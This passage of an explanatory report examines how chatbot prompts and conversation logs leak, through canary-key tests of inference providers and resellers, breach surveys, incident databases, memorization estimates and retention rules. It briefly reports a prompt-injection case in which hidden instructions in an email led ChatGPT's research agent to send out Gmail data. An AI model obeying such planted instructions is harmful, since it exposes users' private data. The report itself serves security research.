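That still doesn't identify the company responsible, because a prompt may pass through several on its way to the model. To find out which one leaked it, the researchers have to compare routes. Here is an invented example with four keys:

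| Planted key | Route of the prompt | Did anyone use the key? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Through a router to host A | Yes |
| 2 | Directly to host A | Yes |
| 3 | Through the same router to host B | No |
| 4 | Directly to host B | No |

Key 1 could have leaked at the router or at host A. But key 2 leaked without going through the router, and key 3 went through the router but was never used, so host A is the likely source. Four keys would be weak evidence, since the thief might not have tried key 3. With many prompts, such accidents matter less.

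A large number also helps to catch a thief who uses very few of the keys:

chance of at least one use = 1 − (1 − share of keys the thief tries)^(number of keys stolen)

If a thief tries a random 1% of the stolen keys, planting five keys gives a 5% chance of catching the thief, and planting 200 gives an 87% chance. These odds don't apply to a thief who ignores AWS keys.

Dragos also tried to map the companies that handle a request, using what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference" (traceroute is a program that lists the machines an internet message passes through). Each prompt included the address of an image on Dragos's server. Any system that fetched the image revealed its own address and the time of the fetch. The researchers also sent slightly broken requests. A router that gets an error from the next system tends to wrap it in its own error message, so the message that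 comes back shows the chain of systems.

Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Customers can't check the retention policy of a company they don't know is involved, though an unidentified system is not evidence of a leak.

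### Break-ins at three inference providers

The earliest of the three break-ins began in mid-July. In the largest, the attackers got every request in which Dragos had planted an AWS key. Dragos had planted a couple of hundred keys, each in a single request to one provider, during a few short periods in late October. The provider had rejected some of those requests before a model ran, which suggested to Dragos that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If it is correct, the attackers had the text before the provider could apply any retention setting.

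The rejected requests also show that memorization did not cause the theft, because no model processed them and so none could have memorized them. The attackers tried some keys from the other requests within hours, too soon for anyone to have realistically trained a model on the prompts and extracted the keys from it.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a flag for zero data retention. This doesn't prove that the providers broke their promise not to store them, because an intruder may have read the requests as they arrived. One attacker seems to have been inside two of the three providers at once, because someone used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server.

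The attackers followed a fairly standard routine with the keys. They listed the storage in each AWS account and searched Secrets Manager and Parameter Store, two services where companies keep passwords and settings. They tried to turn on the AI models that Amazon rents out through its Bedrock service and create new keys for those models. They also tried to add users so they could still get in after the owner canceled the stolen key. Altogether they sent tens of thousands of commands to AWS.

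On November 1, the attacker with access to two providers started using ARTEX, an AI-driven program for testing how well systems withstand attack. It did little except confirm that keys the attacker already had were still valid.

The interest in Bedrock fits the pattern from October, when criminals were stealing access to models to resell it. There was nothing else to take in an empty account. A developer's real key might have opened a customer database, so a thief looking for computing power could also come across personal data. The canaries can't measure how often that happens.

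The keys are strong evidence of theft, but they don't show how common such thefts are. The overall rate of about 0.01%, or a couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts, is meaningless because Dragos spread its prompts over many services and several months. During the late October periods, the rate at that one provider was 100%.

### Resellers who logged the prompts

Some of the people who used the planted secrets got them by selling access to models, without breaking into anything. On one online marketplace, anyone with access to a model can sell that access to others, and each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Sellers set low prices, turned on request logging and read the requests they received.

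Dragos saw people on what looked like home internet connections open the planted links and try the passwords by hand. One of them, using a Mac in France, tried to log in to Dragos's test servers as an administrator with passwords from two prompts. Someone then used the same computer to test several of the AWS keys.

Dragos had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

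These cases are the clearest evidence that a person, and not just a program, was reading other people's prompts. They are easily left out of a count of breaches because the seller was the intended recipient of the request and no intruder got past any defenses. But it makes little difference to Tom, whose chatbot app might use such a router because it is cheap, whether a hacker or a supplier reads about his epilepsy.

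According to Cornelißen, Dragos also found that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. Keys stolen from prompts may therefore supply cheap model access that attracts more prompts, from which more keys can be stolen.

### MiniMax and the opened links

Dragos also found that, between July and October, a Chinese AI developer's systems opened links from more than half of the prompts he sent to its models. For requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention, the share was about two-thirds, so the privacy settings made no visible difference. The program that opened these links also opened links from prompts Dragos had sent to American companies that resell the models.

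Dragos didn't name the developer in its post. On November 26, Reuters reported that it was MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

*OpenRouter Removes ZDR Label After Signs That Third Parties Read MiniMax Prompts* (Song, 2026) reports that somebody opened the researcher's links between 40 and 130 hours after the requests to MiniMax models. On November 21, OpenRouter began emailing paying customers to tell them how many requests their account had sent to MiniMax models, when, and through which companies.

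Three hosting companies, AtlasCloud, Novita and StreamLake, had told OpenRouter that they forwarded requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax. The links were opened in the same way whether a request went through one of these companies or directly to MiniMax. When the researcher ran the same test on other models at the same companies, nobody opened the links, with one exception. This comparison of routes, described in the example above, points to MiniMax. Nobody used the AWS keys in these prompts, unlike in the three break-ins.

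MiniMax published its explanation on November 24, which *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes. The company's security monitoring had extracted web links from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero data retention. It stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it has deleted the links and turned the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed, and that it found no sign of prompts or answers reaching third parties.

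Much of the evidence fits this account. An automatic link checker would open links but ignore keys. MiniMax had also told StreamLake that it used content moderation on its service until October 22, and The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that the link openings ended on the same date. Song cites the objection that a real-time filter would have opened the links immediately, not days later. MiniMax partly answered this in its statement by admitting that it stored the links first.

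Two things remain unexplained, and according to The News International, MiniMax has commented on neither:

- **Code downloads.** After October 22, somebody using another company's cloud tried to download private code collections that Dragos had mentioned in its prompts. This happened only with prompts to MiniMax's models.
- **A link in a work chat.** Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, its link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai.

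Dragos had revealed only the first eight characters of that link to the provider, so whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full link. The Hacker News concludes that the person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but the link could also have come from the security logs MiniMax describes. The person may even have been an employee looking into Dragos's complaint. Either way, at least one link from the prompts reached people as well as a program.

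Storing only the links can still expose documents, because many document services let in anyone who has the right link. Suppose Tom had pasted a private link to his clinic letter instead of attaching the file. A security program that opened the link would have fetched the letter, and anyone who later found the link in the logs could have done the same.

Like MiniMax, a large American provider kept links. It was still visiting one of Dragos's links more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service may need to open a link once to answer a question, but that doesn't explain the later visits.

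### OpenRouter's removals and the providers' notices

On November 22, OpenRouter announced that it had removed three providers and that 125 endpoints (each one provider's version of one model) no longer qualified for zero data retention. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says that the researchers had flagged some of these providers and that OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so not all 125 had failed a test. OpenRouter also said that the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

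Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, reports that OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from more than 80 providers. By that rough count, OpenRouter removed under 4% of its providers. The share with a leak could be higher, because OpenRouter may not have removed every provider that had one.

Rašić argues that this "was no security breach" and that the system worked as designed, except that some providers broke their promises. That fairly describes the resellers and MiniMax, but not the three providers with intruders in their systems, who didn't know that anyone was reading the requests.

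By December 1, OpenRouter had not said which providers it removed. Dragos has not named the three breached providers, and neither company has said whether the two groups are the same.

OpenRouter's announcement does link to notices from three providers that had gone public: Together AI, Phala and Novita. It adds that not all affected providers have done so. Cornelißen summarizes what the three reported:

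| Provider | What went wrong | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | A coding agent published an access token, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Requests to three models, mainly on June 24 and July 4, 8 and 14 |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server that lacked some of its usual protections and could read requests during processing | Requests to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter, October 21 to November 8 |
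| Novita | A routing error sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service | No dates given |

Together AI's *Security event* (2026) says that the incident involved a subset of the prompts sent to the company's inference service in June and July. The coding agent, an AI program that writes and edits software, had been working on a public GitHub project. The project included a token for a private collection on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Whoever downloaded the prompts from that collection searched them for credentials.

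An AI caused this leak by saving a password where everyone could see it, as a careless programmer might. It was an infrastructure breach. The models that had answered the prompts played no part, and nobody extracted anything from their weights. The prompts could leak only because Together AI had kept samples of them. The company has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

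Only Novita's notice clearly matches one of Dragos's findings, because OpenRouter named Novita in its email as one of the companies that had forwarded requests to MiniMax. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has connected the incidents at Together AI or Phala to any of the three break-ins, and similar dates wouldn't be enough to show a connection. Some of the prompts taken from Together AI were from June, before Dragos sent its first canary.

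Atlas Cloud, another reseller of MiniMax's models, cut off traffic to MiniMax and told users of three of those models on its platform to treat every secret in their prompts as exposed.

These responses are useful evidence because Dragos is a security company with an interest in being noticed, and outsiders can't repeat its test for last July. MiniMax has admitted to opening the links, Novita has admitted to the forwarding, and OpenRouter gave up business after its own investigation. The three break-ins have less outside support because the companies involved haven't been publicly identified.

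### Scans of many apps for one mistake

A researcher can run a scan without planting secrets by picking one mistake, writing a program that checks for it and running the program on a long list of apps.

Harry, the researcher in the Chat & Ask AI case, scanned 200 iPhone apps, not all of them chatbots, and found the same Firebase mistake in 103. A researcher looking for leaks has good reason to choose apps that are likely to have them, and if Harry did, the percentage applies only to those 200. If he had chosen the apps at random, the true share among all such apps would probably be between about 45% and 58%.

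Even so, the scan found the same mistake in 102 other apps, which makes it hard to attribute the Codeway leak to one unusually careless developer.

IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Exposed 3,784 Medical Exams and Navy Contractor Data* (2026) reports that Claroc examined apps people had made with Grok Build, an AI tool for writing software, and found more than 35,000 that anyone could open without signing in. Some contained sensitive information about workers and companies.

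The figure of 35,000 is a poor guide to how many apps leaked private data, because many small apps, such as a tip calculator or a café menu, are meant to be public. Calculating a leak rate would require dividing the number of open apps that contain private data by the number of apps Claroc examined. The exposed records were not conversations. They are relevant to chatbots mainly because chatbot apps use the same kinds of databases and logins, and because AI tools now let people with little knowledge of security publish apps quickly.

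Both scans measure exposure and can't detect theft. The Dragos study is stronger on theft because it detected people using what they had read. The scans' advantage is that they cover a list of apps, including those without the mistake.

The test of chatbot websites by Bekos and colleagues had both advantages, so its finding that nine of 42 sites sent a prompt word for word is an actual rate of leaks. That rate covers only data leaving the user's browser, though, and the method couldn't have detected an intruder at an inference provider or an employee reading the log.

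### Leaks these tests would miss

A canary reveals a breach only if someone tries to use it. Dragos detected the thieves at the three providers because they tried the AWS keys, which are worth money if they work. Tom's question about epilepsy contains no login credentials, so an attacker could copy a million messages like it to read, sell or use for blackmail without ever trying the keys. Dragos may therefore have missed breaches at other providers it tested, and three is a minimum.

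Some of the planted secrets may trigger alerts later. One link drew visitors more than two months after Dragos sent it, and a prompt sent in November was at most a few weeks old when Dragos published. A criminal who buys the stolen prompts next year could still try the keys.

Dragos sent prompts to models as a developer's program would, often through routers and resellers. Many of the leaks occurred in the part of this market where customers accept an unfamiliar supplier because it is cheap or convenient. People who use a large company's own chatbot may avoid most of those suppliers, so the results can't be applied directly to them. The results may well apply to users of wrapper apps, whose developers have a strong incentive to keep the cost of each message down.

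Planting secrets in live requests is also a poor way to test whether old conversations are secure. Most of Dragos's canaries tested whether anyone was reading requests as they came in or shortly afterwards. A chatbot company may keep a user's chats for years in a database that these requests never reach. To test that database, researchers would have to open ordinary accounts, write canaries into the chats and wait, perhaps for a long time.

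The same accounts could test memorization. The researchers would let the company train on their chats, then ask its later models for the invented phone numbers they had planted. They would probably have to repeat each number many times, since a single mention left no measurable trace in Google's Smart Compose experiment. The test would require a new model and take many months, whereas the October thieves needed only hours.

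## What breach statistics and incident databases show

IBM and Verizon each publish a yearly report on breaches across all industries, and two public databases collect reports of AI going wrong. These sources cover far more organizations than Dragos tested, but none was designed to compare memorization with infrastructure breaches, and only IBM has a figure for something close to memorization.

### IBM's survey of breached companies

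For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, the Ponemon Institute interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organizations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. IBM, which sells data-security software, paid for the study, analyzed the results and published them.

Thirteen percent of the organizations said that a security incident involving their AI models or applications had led to a breach, and another 8% weren't sure. The sample included only organizations that had suffered a breach, so 13% isn't the share of all companies whose AI leaks data. The question also covered many AI systems besides chatbots, such as a bank's fraud detector.

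IBM then broke the AI incidents down by type, and an organization could report more than one:

| Type of AI incident | Share of affected organizations |
|---|---|
| Supply chain, including compromised apps, APIs and plug-ins | 30% |
| Model inversion (working out training data from a model's answers) | 24% |
| Model evasion (feeding a model inputs that make it misbehave) | 21% |
| Prompt injection | 17% |
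| Data poisoning (tampering with training data) | 15% |

Model inversion is the closest of these to memorization, and its 24% share counts against the view that infrastructure breaches dominate. Thirteen percent of 600 is 78 organizations, so about 23 reported a supply chain incident and about 19 model inversion. IBM warns that its sample isn't scientific and that margins of error can't be applied to it, so this small difference means little.

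There are good reasons to doubt the 19, however. They would far outnumber the publicly documented cases in which someone other than a researcher extracted training data. The interviewees included chief executives and heads of finance as well as security staff, and they may not all have meant the same thing by model inversion. The term also covers guessing facts about people in the training data, which doesn't require the model to have memorized any text. Ponemon didn't record which organizations were involved, so nobody can check what happened to them.

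IBM (2026) repeated the survey, covering breaches at 602 organizations from March 2025 to February 2026. The share reporting an AI breach rose from 13% to 21%, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations affecting AI systems (27%). The 2025 breakdown didn't list misconfigurations, so the two breakdowns aren't directly comparable.

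IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of the AI breaches it covers came from weaknesses in companies' wider systems rather than flaws in a particular model. It gives model inversion the highest average cost of any AI incident, $6.07 million, but doesn't give its frequency. These figures cover the breached company's own costs, such as investigations and lost customers, and don't measure harm to the people whose data was involved.

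Ponemon's survey also excludes very small and very large breaches to keep its averages stable. The 2025 sample included breaches of up to 113,620 records. The 2026 limit was 115,380, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). The Chat & Ask AI and McHire leaks were hundreds of times too large to be included.

### Verizon's count of breaches

Verizon's data is much broader. The 2025 edition covered 12,195 breaches in 139 countries between November 2023 and October 2024 (ASIS International, 2025), and the 2026 edition covered nearly twice as many breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supply the cases. Verizon pays for the report and, like IBM, sells security services. In a sheet from Verizon (2025), one of the AI findings appears on the same page as a list of the company's products.

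Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) found that 15% of employees routinely used generative AI on their work devices. IT Brew's *Verizon’s DBIR sees more ‘self-inflicted’ GenAI troubles* (2025) reports that 72% of those employees had signed up with a non-corporate email address. In the 2026 edition, Verizon found that 45% of employees were regular users and that 67% of users had non-corporate accounts. Source code was the most common material they submitted to outside AI services against company policy.

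These figures measure what people put into chatbots, not how often that data leaks, so calling them "AI data leaks" in a headline is imprecise. They matter here because every paste adds to a conversation log that someone might later steal, and an employer can't delete a log that belongs to an employee's private account.

The 2026 edition also has a section on attackers who use AI. Verizon based it on 793 people whom Anthropic had penalized for misusing Claude, according to a security blogger's account, *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). According to the same account, Verizon treats the Drift thefts as a case of third-party involvement and doesn't single out the fact that Drift is a chatbot.

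Verizon sorts the causes of breaches into seven categories: malware, hacking, social, misuse, physical, error and environmental. If a model outputs a memorized phone number, the leak would probably count as error. But such a case seems unlikely to reach Verizon, since the person whose number leaked wouldn't hire a forensic firm or file a cyber insurance claim. Verizon's breach data would therefore include very few memorization leaks even if they were common.

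### What the incident databases contain

The OECD's incident monitor groups news articles about AI by event and publishes an AI-written summary and classification of each event. It uses the definitions in the OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024), in which an incident is an event where an AI system led to harm and a hazard is an event where one could plausibly lead to harm.

The OECD monitor classifies the Bondu leak as an incident and lists the type of harm as "human or fundamental rights", the affected group as children and the system's task as chatbots. The entry has no field for how the data got out, so anyone comparing leaks from open databases with leaks of memorized text has to read the entries one by one.

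Those entries cover different kinds of privacy failure. The Bondu incident was an infrastructure leak. Meta's assistant may have memorized the phone number it gave out on WhatsApp, but it may equally have made it up. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) describes how an assistant could be tricked. Researchers at the security company Radware found that hidden instructions in an email could make ChatGPT's research agent send out data from the user's Gmail account. OpenAI fixed the flaw after they reported it.

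Some entries don't involve a leak by a chatbot company. OECD's *Experts Warn of Privacy and Security Risks in Sharing Sensitive Data* (2025) records experts advising people to be careful. OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees* (2025) covers a study by the security company LayerX, which found that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into AI tools. The monitor lists this as harm that has already happened. A single entry can therefore cover anything from a warning that involves nobody's data to the habits of a whole workforce.

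An entry can also combine unrelated events. OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026) covers both a ChatGPT flaw that OpenAI had patched and weaknesses in OpenClaw, an AI agent program. The OpenClaw weaknesses exposed more than 170,000 installations and reportedly cost some people money. The entry's explanation of its classification begins with a third product, Langflow, which the summary doesn't mention.

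The AI Incident Database, a separate project, has similar problems with privacy cases. Its entry *Alleged ChatGPT Account Compromise Reportedly Led to Unintended Data Exposure* concerns a user who reported unfamiliar conversations in his ChatGPT history, some containing login details. OpenAI said someone had taken over his account. The database labels the cause as human, the timing as after deployment and the act as intentional. A criminal extracting memorized text from a chatbot would get the same labels, so they don't distinguish that kind of attack from an account takeover.

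None of these entries documents a model giving a stranger personal data that it had clearly memorized. This is only weak evidence that such leaks don't happen, because both databases depend on someone reporting them.

### The OmniGPT claim

The OmniGPT breach, which Mireshghallah and Li list as a real incident, may not have happened as described. On January 27, 2025, the security research group KrakenLabs drew attention to a seller called Gloomer, who was asking $100 for data from OmniGPT, a wrapper app. SecureWorld, a security news site, reports that the offer included 34 million chat messages, 30,000 email addresses and more than 6,000 links to uploaded files.

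Gloomer posted data on a criminal forum about two weeks later. SiliconANGLE's *AI aggregator OmniGPT reportedly breached, leaking sensitive user data online* (2025) describes this as the whole collection, while teiss, another security news site, mentions only samples. OmniGPT made no public statement. NHIMG, a group that runs courses on protecting machine credentials, looked for a later confirmation and found none.

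The samples make it fairly likely that Gloomer had some real data, but nobody independent has established how much or where it came from. It is also unclear whether the 34 million figure counts messages or lines of text, because the seller claims "over 34 million lines" of messages in the post that teiss quotes. If a typical chatbot answer runs to several lines, the number of messages would be much smaller, which would help explain the improbable average of more than a thousand per account.

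Others repeated the story without the doubt. PointGuard AI, a security company with its own incident tracker, writes that OmniGPT "reported a breach", although OmniGPT had said nothing. Rankiteo's *OmniGPT’s Catastrophic Leak* describes the same seller posting on the same day in February, but gives the figures as 300,000 users and 300 million messages. The message count matches the Chat & Ask AI leak, so the writer may have confused the two incidents.

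Anyone adding up breaches from trackers like these could count OmniGPT twice, for a total of 334 million messages. Verizon's definition should exclude it until someone confirms the disclosure. IBM could include it only if OmniGPT had taken part in its survey, and even then the claimed number of records would far exceed the survey's limit.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists the main cases, with OmniGPT marked as alleged. High sensitivity means private conversations or messages, medium means contact details or credentials, and low means text that was already public.

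| Case | Kind of leak | Records | Sensitivity | Confirmed theft | Discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat & Ask AI | Infrastructure | 300 million messages | High | Only by the researcher | Independent researcher |
| McHire | Infrastructure | 64 million applications | Medium | Only by the researchers | Independent researchers |
| DeepSeek | Infrastructure | Over 1 million log entries | High | No | Security company |
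| 302.ai | Infrastructure | 144,000 chat logs | High | No | News site |
| Bondu | Infrastructure | Over 50,000 transcripts | High | No | Independent researchers |
| Vyro AI | Infrastructure | 116 gigabytes of logs | High | No | Researcher |
| ChatGPT caching fault | Infrastructure | Unknown number of chat titles | High | No, but other users saw titles | Users |
| Drift | Infrastructure | Up to 700 or so organizations' data | Medium | Yes | Companies involved |
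| Mixpanel | Infrastructure | Unknown | Medium | Yes | Mixpanel |
| Fireworks | Infrastructure | Under 1% of Notion's workspaces, plus Cursor sessions | High | Yes | Fireworks |
| Three inference providers | Infrastructure | Unknown | High | Yes | Security company |
| OmniGPT | Infrastructure, alleged | 34 million lines claimed | High | Claimed by the seller | The seller |
| ChatGPT extraction, 2023 | Memorization | Over 10,000 passages | Low | Only by the researchers | Researchers |
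| Newspaper staff's emails | Memorization, perhaps partly guesses | Over 30 people | Medium | Only by the researchers | Researchers |
| Copilot access keys | Memorization | Two working keys | Medium | Only by the researchers | Researchers |
| Iruda | Stored replies sent to strangers | Unknown | High | No | Users |
| Spanish engineer's number | Unclear | One phone number | Medium | No, but callers used it | The engineer |
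| ChatGPT research agent | Tricked assistant | None known | High | No | Security company |

Companies found only three of the 11 confirmed infrastructure cases themselves, and all three were thefts. In IBM's 2025 survey, companies' own staff and tools detected 50% of breaches, helpful outsiders found 31%, and the attackers themselves disclosed the rest. If those proportions held for chatbot companies, there would be about ten open systems that companies had found and closed on their own, in addition to the six in the table that outsiders reported. Small startups may well be worse at detecting their own breaches than IBM's sample, which IBM thinks leans towards organizations with mature security programs. Either way, the table is missing infrastructure leaks as well as memorization leaks.

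### How much harder to detect memorization would have to be

The cases people know about depend on how many leaks there are and how easily someone notices them:

observed leaks = true leaks × chance of detection

Infrastructure breaches outnumber memorization leaks in the table by 11 to three, or about 3.7 times. Memorization leaks would still be more common overall if infrastructure breaches were more than 3.7 times as likely to become known. For example, if half of all infrastructure breaches become known, the 11 in the table imply a total of 22. The three memorization leaks would imply a higher total if fewer than about 14% of such leaks became known.

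That could easily be true, because victims rarely find out, so the number of known cases is almost useless for ranking the two risks.

The count of thefts is also less decisive than it looks. The table has four rows with a confirmed theft by a criminal or other intruder, and all four are infrastructure breaches rather than memorization. But if such a search found three memorization thefts on average, it would still find none about 5% of the time by chance. These counts are therefore compatible with memorization thefts being nearly as common as thefts through infrastructure breaches, even before allowing for how hard memorization thefts are to detect.

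Counting people or messages gives a much larger gap. The last two rows below use only one infrastructure case, Chat & Ask AI. They also assume that each passage extracted from ChatGPT exposed a different person, which probably greatly overstates how many people were exposed through memorization.

| Unit | Infrastructure | Memorization | Times harder to detect before the ranking reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
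| Cases | 11 | 3 | 3.7 |
| People | 25 million | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Messages or passages | 300 million | 10,000 | 30,000 |

If known cases covered one in ten of the people exposed by infrastructure breaches, the real total would be 250 million. For memorization to match that total, known cases would have to cover only one in 25,000 of the people whose data models have exposed.

Researchers don't have to wait for victims to complain, because they have been questioning models themselves since 2018. A gap that large is possible, since victims can't see these leaks, but only if researchers are also missing nearly all of them.

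### How much text can come out

The volume of text is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a leak. The 10,000 passages extracted from ChatGPT come to 2.3 megabytes, at about 38 words each and six bytes a word. If the messages in the Chat & Ask AI database were about as long, the database held 68 gigabytes, or 30,000 times as much. The researchers would have extracted more from ChatGPT with a bigger budget, but they would have needed to spend far more than $200 to close that gap.

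A large enough model could store everything Chat & Ask AI's users had written, if training made it use its capacity that way, but a small model could not. At the highest estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can hold only about a nineteenth of that database. A model with a trillion parameters could hold 450 gigabytes at the same estimate and 100 gigabytes at the lowest estimate, 0.8 bits, which is still more than the database.

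Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned a model on chat passages, and it memorized 4.1% of them. At that rate, a model fine-tuned on the 300 million messages in the database would memorize about 12 million. With ten times the parameters, the rate would rise to about 10%, or 31 million messages. These rates might be different for a data set this large. An attacker would also need to know the first half of each passage to extract the rest, whereas a copy of the database contains all 300 million messages.

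Memorization of contact details is harder to rule out because they are so short. Identifying one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits, and so does storing a ten-digit phone number. A mid-sized model with 4.6 billion parameters therefore has enough capacity to store the names and numbers of 250 million people. It is unlikely to memorize them all, because most people's numbers aren't repeated across dozens of web pages. It is far less likely to memorize private conversations, which are longer and usually appear only once.

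## What conversation logs contain, how long they are kept and who can reach them

When someone copies a chat database, the damage depends on what people have written and how far back the messages go. Researchers have studied what people write by collecting conversations that users agreed to share. Companies decide how long to keep logs, although users can shorten that period and courts can extend it.

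### What people tell chatbots

In *Trust No Bot* (2024), an early large study, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. They took no more than one conversation from any internet address so that heavy users would not dominate. They ran a commercial detector for names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, and had GPT-4 look for sensitive topics that such a detector misses, such as drug use or sexual preferences.

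The detector found an identifier in over 70% of the conversations, and almost 15% touched on another sensitive topic. The 70% is probably too high as a measure of private information, because the detector also counts organizations and characters in stories. However, WildChat's creators had already removed some identifiers before publishing the collection, and they missed others, including a real passport number and access tokens for online services. Nearly half of the translation requests contained an identifier, perhaps because people often need a translation of a letter or an official form.

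People may treat a free research chatbot differently from their own account, so newer studies ask users to donate their exported ChatGPT histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used GPT-4o to label nearly 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025. GPT-4o flagged personal data in 35% of the conversations and 22% of the turns. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1%, and mental health made up another 5.7%. In a sample that people also labeled, GPT-4o was right about personal data 79% of the time, so the 35% is a rough figure.

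Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied complete ChatGPT histories from users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their model flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing personal information. More than half of the flagged messages were about work and education, habits or mood, and many of those would do little harm on their own. But about 8,000 of the flagged messages (1.87%) contained account credentials, which is one in every 155 messages that users sent.

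Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched 179,057 conversations from the same group of donors and found health information in 21.31%. Their definition was broad and included diet, exercise and sleep. Zaman and Garimella, who gave each flagged message a single label, put only about 1.8% of all messages under physical or mental health. Users sent an average of six messages per conversation, so even if each of those health messages came from a different conversation, they would appear in only 11% of conversations. At least about half of the 21% therefore seems to come from the broader definition. Zaman and Hoque rated a much smaller share, 3.62%, as high or extreme risk, for reasons such as a stigmatized condition or a precise location.

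All the donors chose to share their chat histories, and someone with a lot to hide would be less likely to do that, so the most damaging conversations may be more common than these studies suggest.

### Retention rules in late 2026

The main consumer rules are in OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Mistral AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025). Mistral is a smaller French developer that makes the chatbot Le Chat.

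| Company | A chat the user never deletes | Longer periods for some data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No time limit | As long as security or the law requires |
| Anthropic | No fixed time limit | Training copies, up to 5 years; feedback, 5 years; flagged chats, up to 2 years; the scores from flagging, up to 7 years |
| Google | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Chats seen by human reviewers, up to 3 years |
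| Mistral | Until the user closes the account | As long as legal duties or disputes require |

Chatbot companies often mention a 30-day period for removing chats. At OpenAI and Anthropic, it starts only when the user deletes a chat. OpenAI keeps an undeleted chat for as long as the user has the account. A deleted chat disappears from the user's screen at once, and OpenAI then has up to 30 days to remove it from its systems, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons.

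Deleting the chat might not delete the clinic letter, because ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately. Tom would then have to find and delete that copy as well. If he had let ChatGPT read his email and later disconnected the account, any email text already used in a conversation would stay there, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

Providers retain less data from temporary chats than from ordinary ones. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days, and according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*, it doesn't use them to train its models or add to the chatbot's memory unless the user saves them. Google keeps its temporary chats for 72 hours.

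Companies keep chats longest when they have selected them for a purpose such as training or human review. If a user allows training, Anthropic keeps training copies of their chats for five years, with identifying details removed. It also keeps anything submitted with a thumbs up or down for five years, half the ten years that Mireshghallah and Li reported in 2025. At Google, a chat that a human reviewer has read stays for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Users can't tell from their chat history whether a reviewer has read any of their chats.

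Business customers often get a 30-day limit that starts when the company receives the data. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets one for its API, with exceptions such as legal duties and misuse investigations. Some customers had negotiated zero data retention, but since June 2026 Anthropic has by default required 30 days of storage for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) explains that some misuse may be visible only across many stored requests, such as an espionage campaign or hundreds of slightly different prompts sent to get around a model's safeguards.

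The argument for storing prompts is reasonable, but stored prompts can also be stolen. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception for eligible businesses and a planned option to keep monitoring data on the customer's own cloud servers.

### What a thief would find after 30 days or five years

Suppose Tom has ten conversations a week, and a thief copies his whole log. The number of conversations in it is simple to work out:

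conversations in the log = conversations per week × weeks the company keeps them

The table applies the shares from *Bowling with ChatGPT* and from Zaman and Hoque to three retention periods.

| Retention period | Conversations | With personal data (35%) | With health information (21.31%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43 | 15 | 9 |
| 18 months | 780 | 273 | 166 |
| Five years | 2,600 | 910 | 554 |

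The five-year log is about 60 times as large as the 30-day one, and it also shows changes over time. The nine conversations about health in the 30-day log might cover a cold and a sore back, while the 554 in the five-year log could cover an illness from the first symptoms to its effect on Tom's job.

Longer retention also makes it more likely that a particular conversation is still stored when a breach happens. If exactly one breach happens at a random moment in the ten years after Tom asks about epilepsy, the chance that the thief finds his question is 50% under five-year retention and less than 1% under 30-day retention.

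Most consumer logs don't match either period. Tom's chats are kept for about 30 days only if he deletes each one immediately or always uses temporary chats. If he deletes nothing, his log at OpenAI will pass 2,600 conversations and keep growing. A thief who stole Anthropic's five-year training copies would find text without account details. Tom's name would be there only if he had typed it and the company had failed to remove it. Ten conversations a week is also a lot. Half of the donors in Zaman and Hoque's study had 75 or fewer in their entire history, even after the researchers excluded the least active users.

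### The *New York Times* case and suspended deletion

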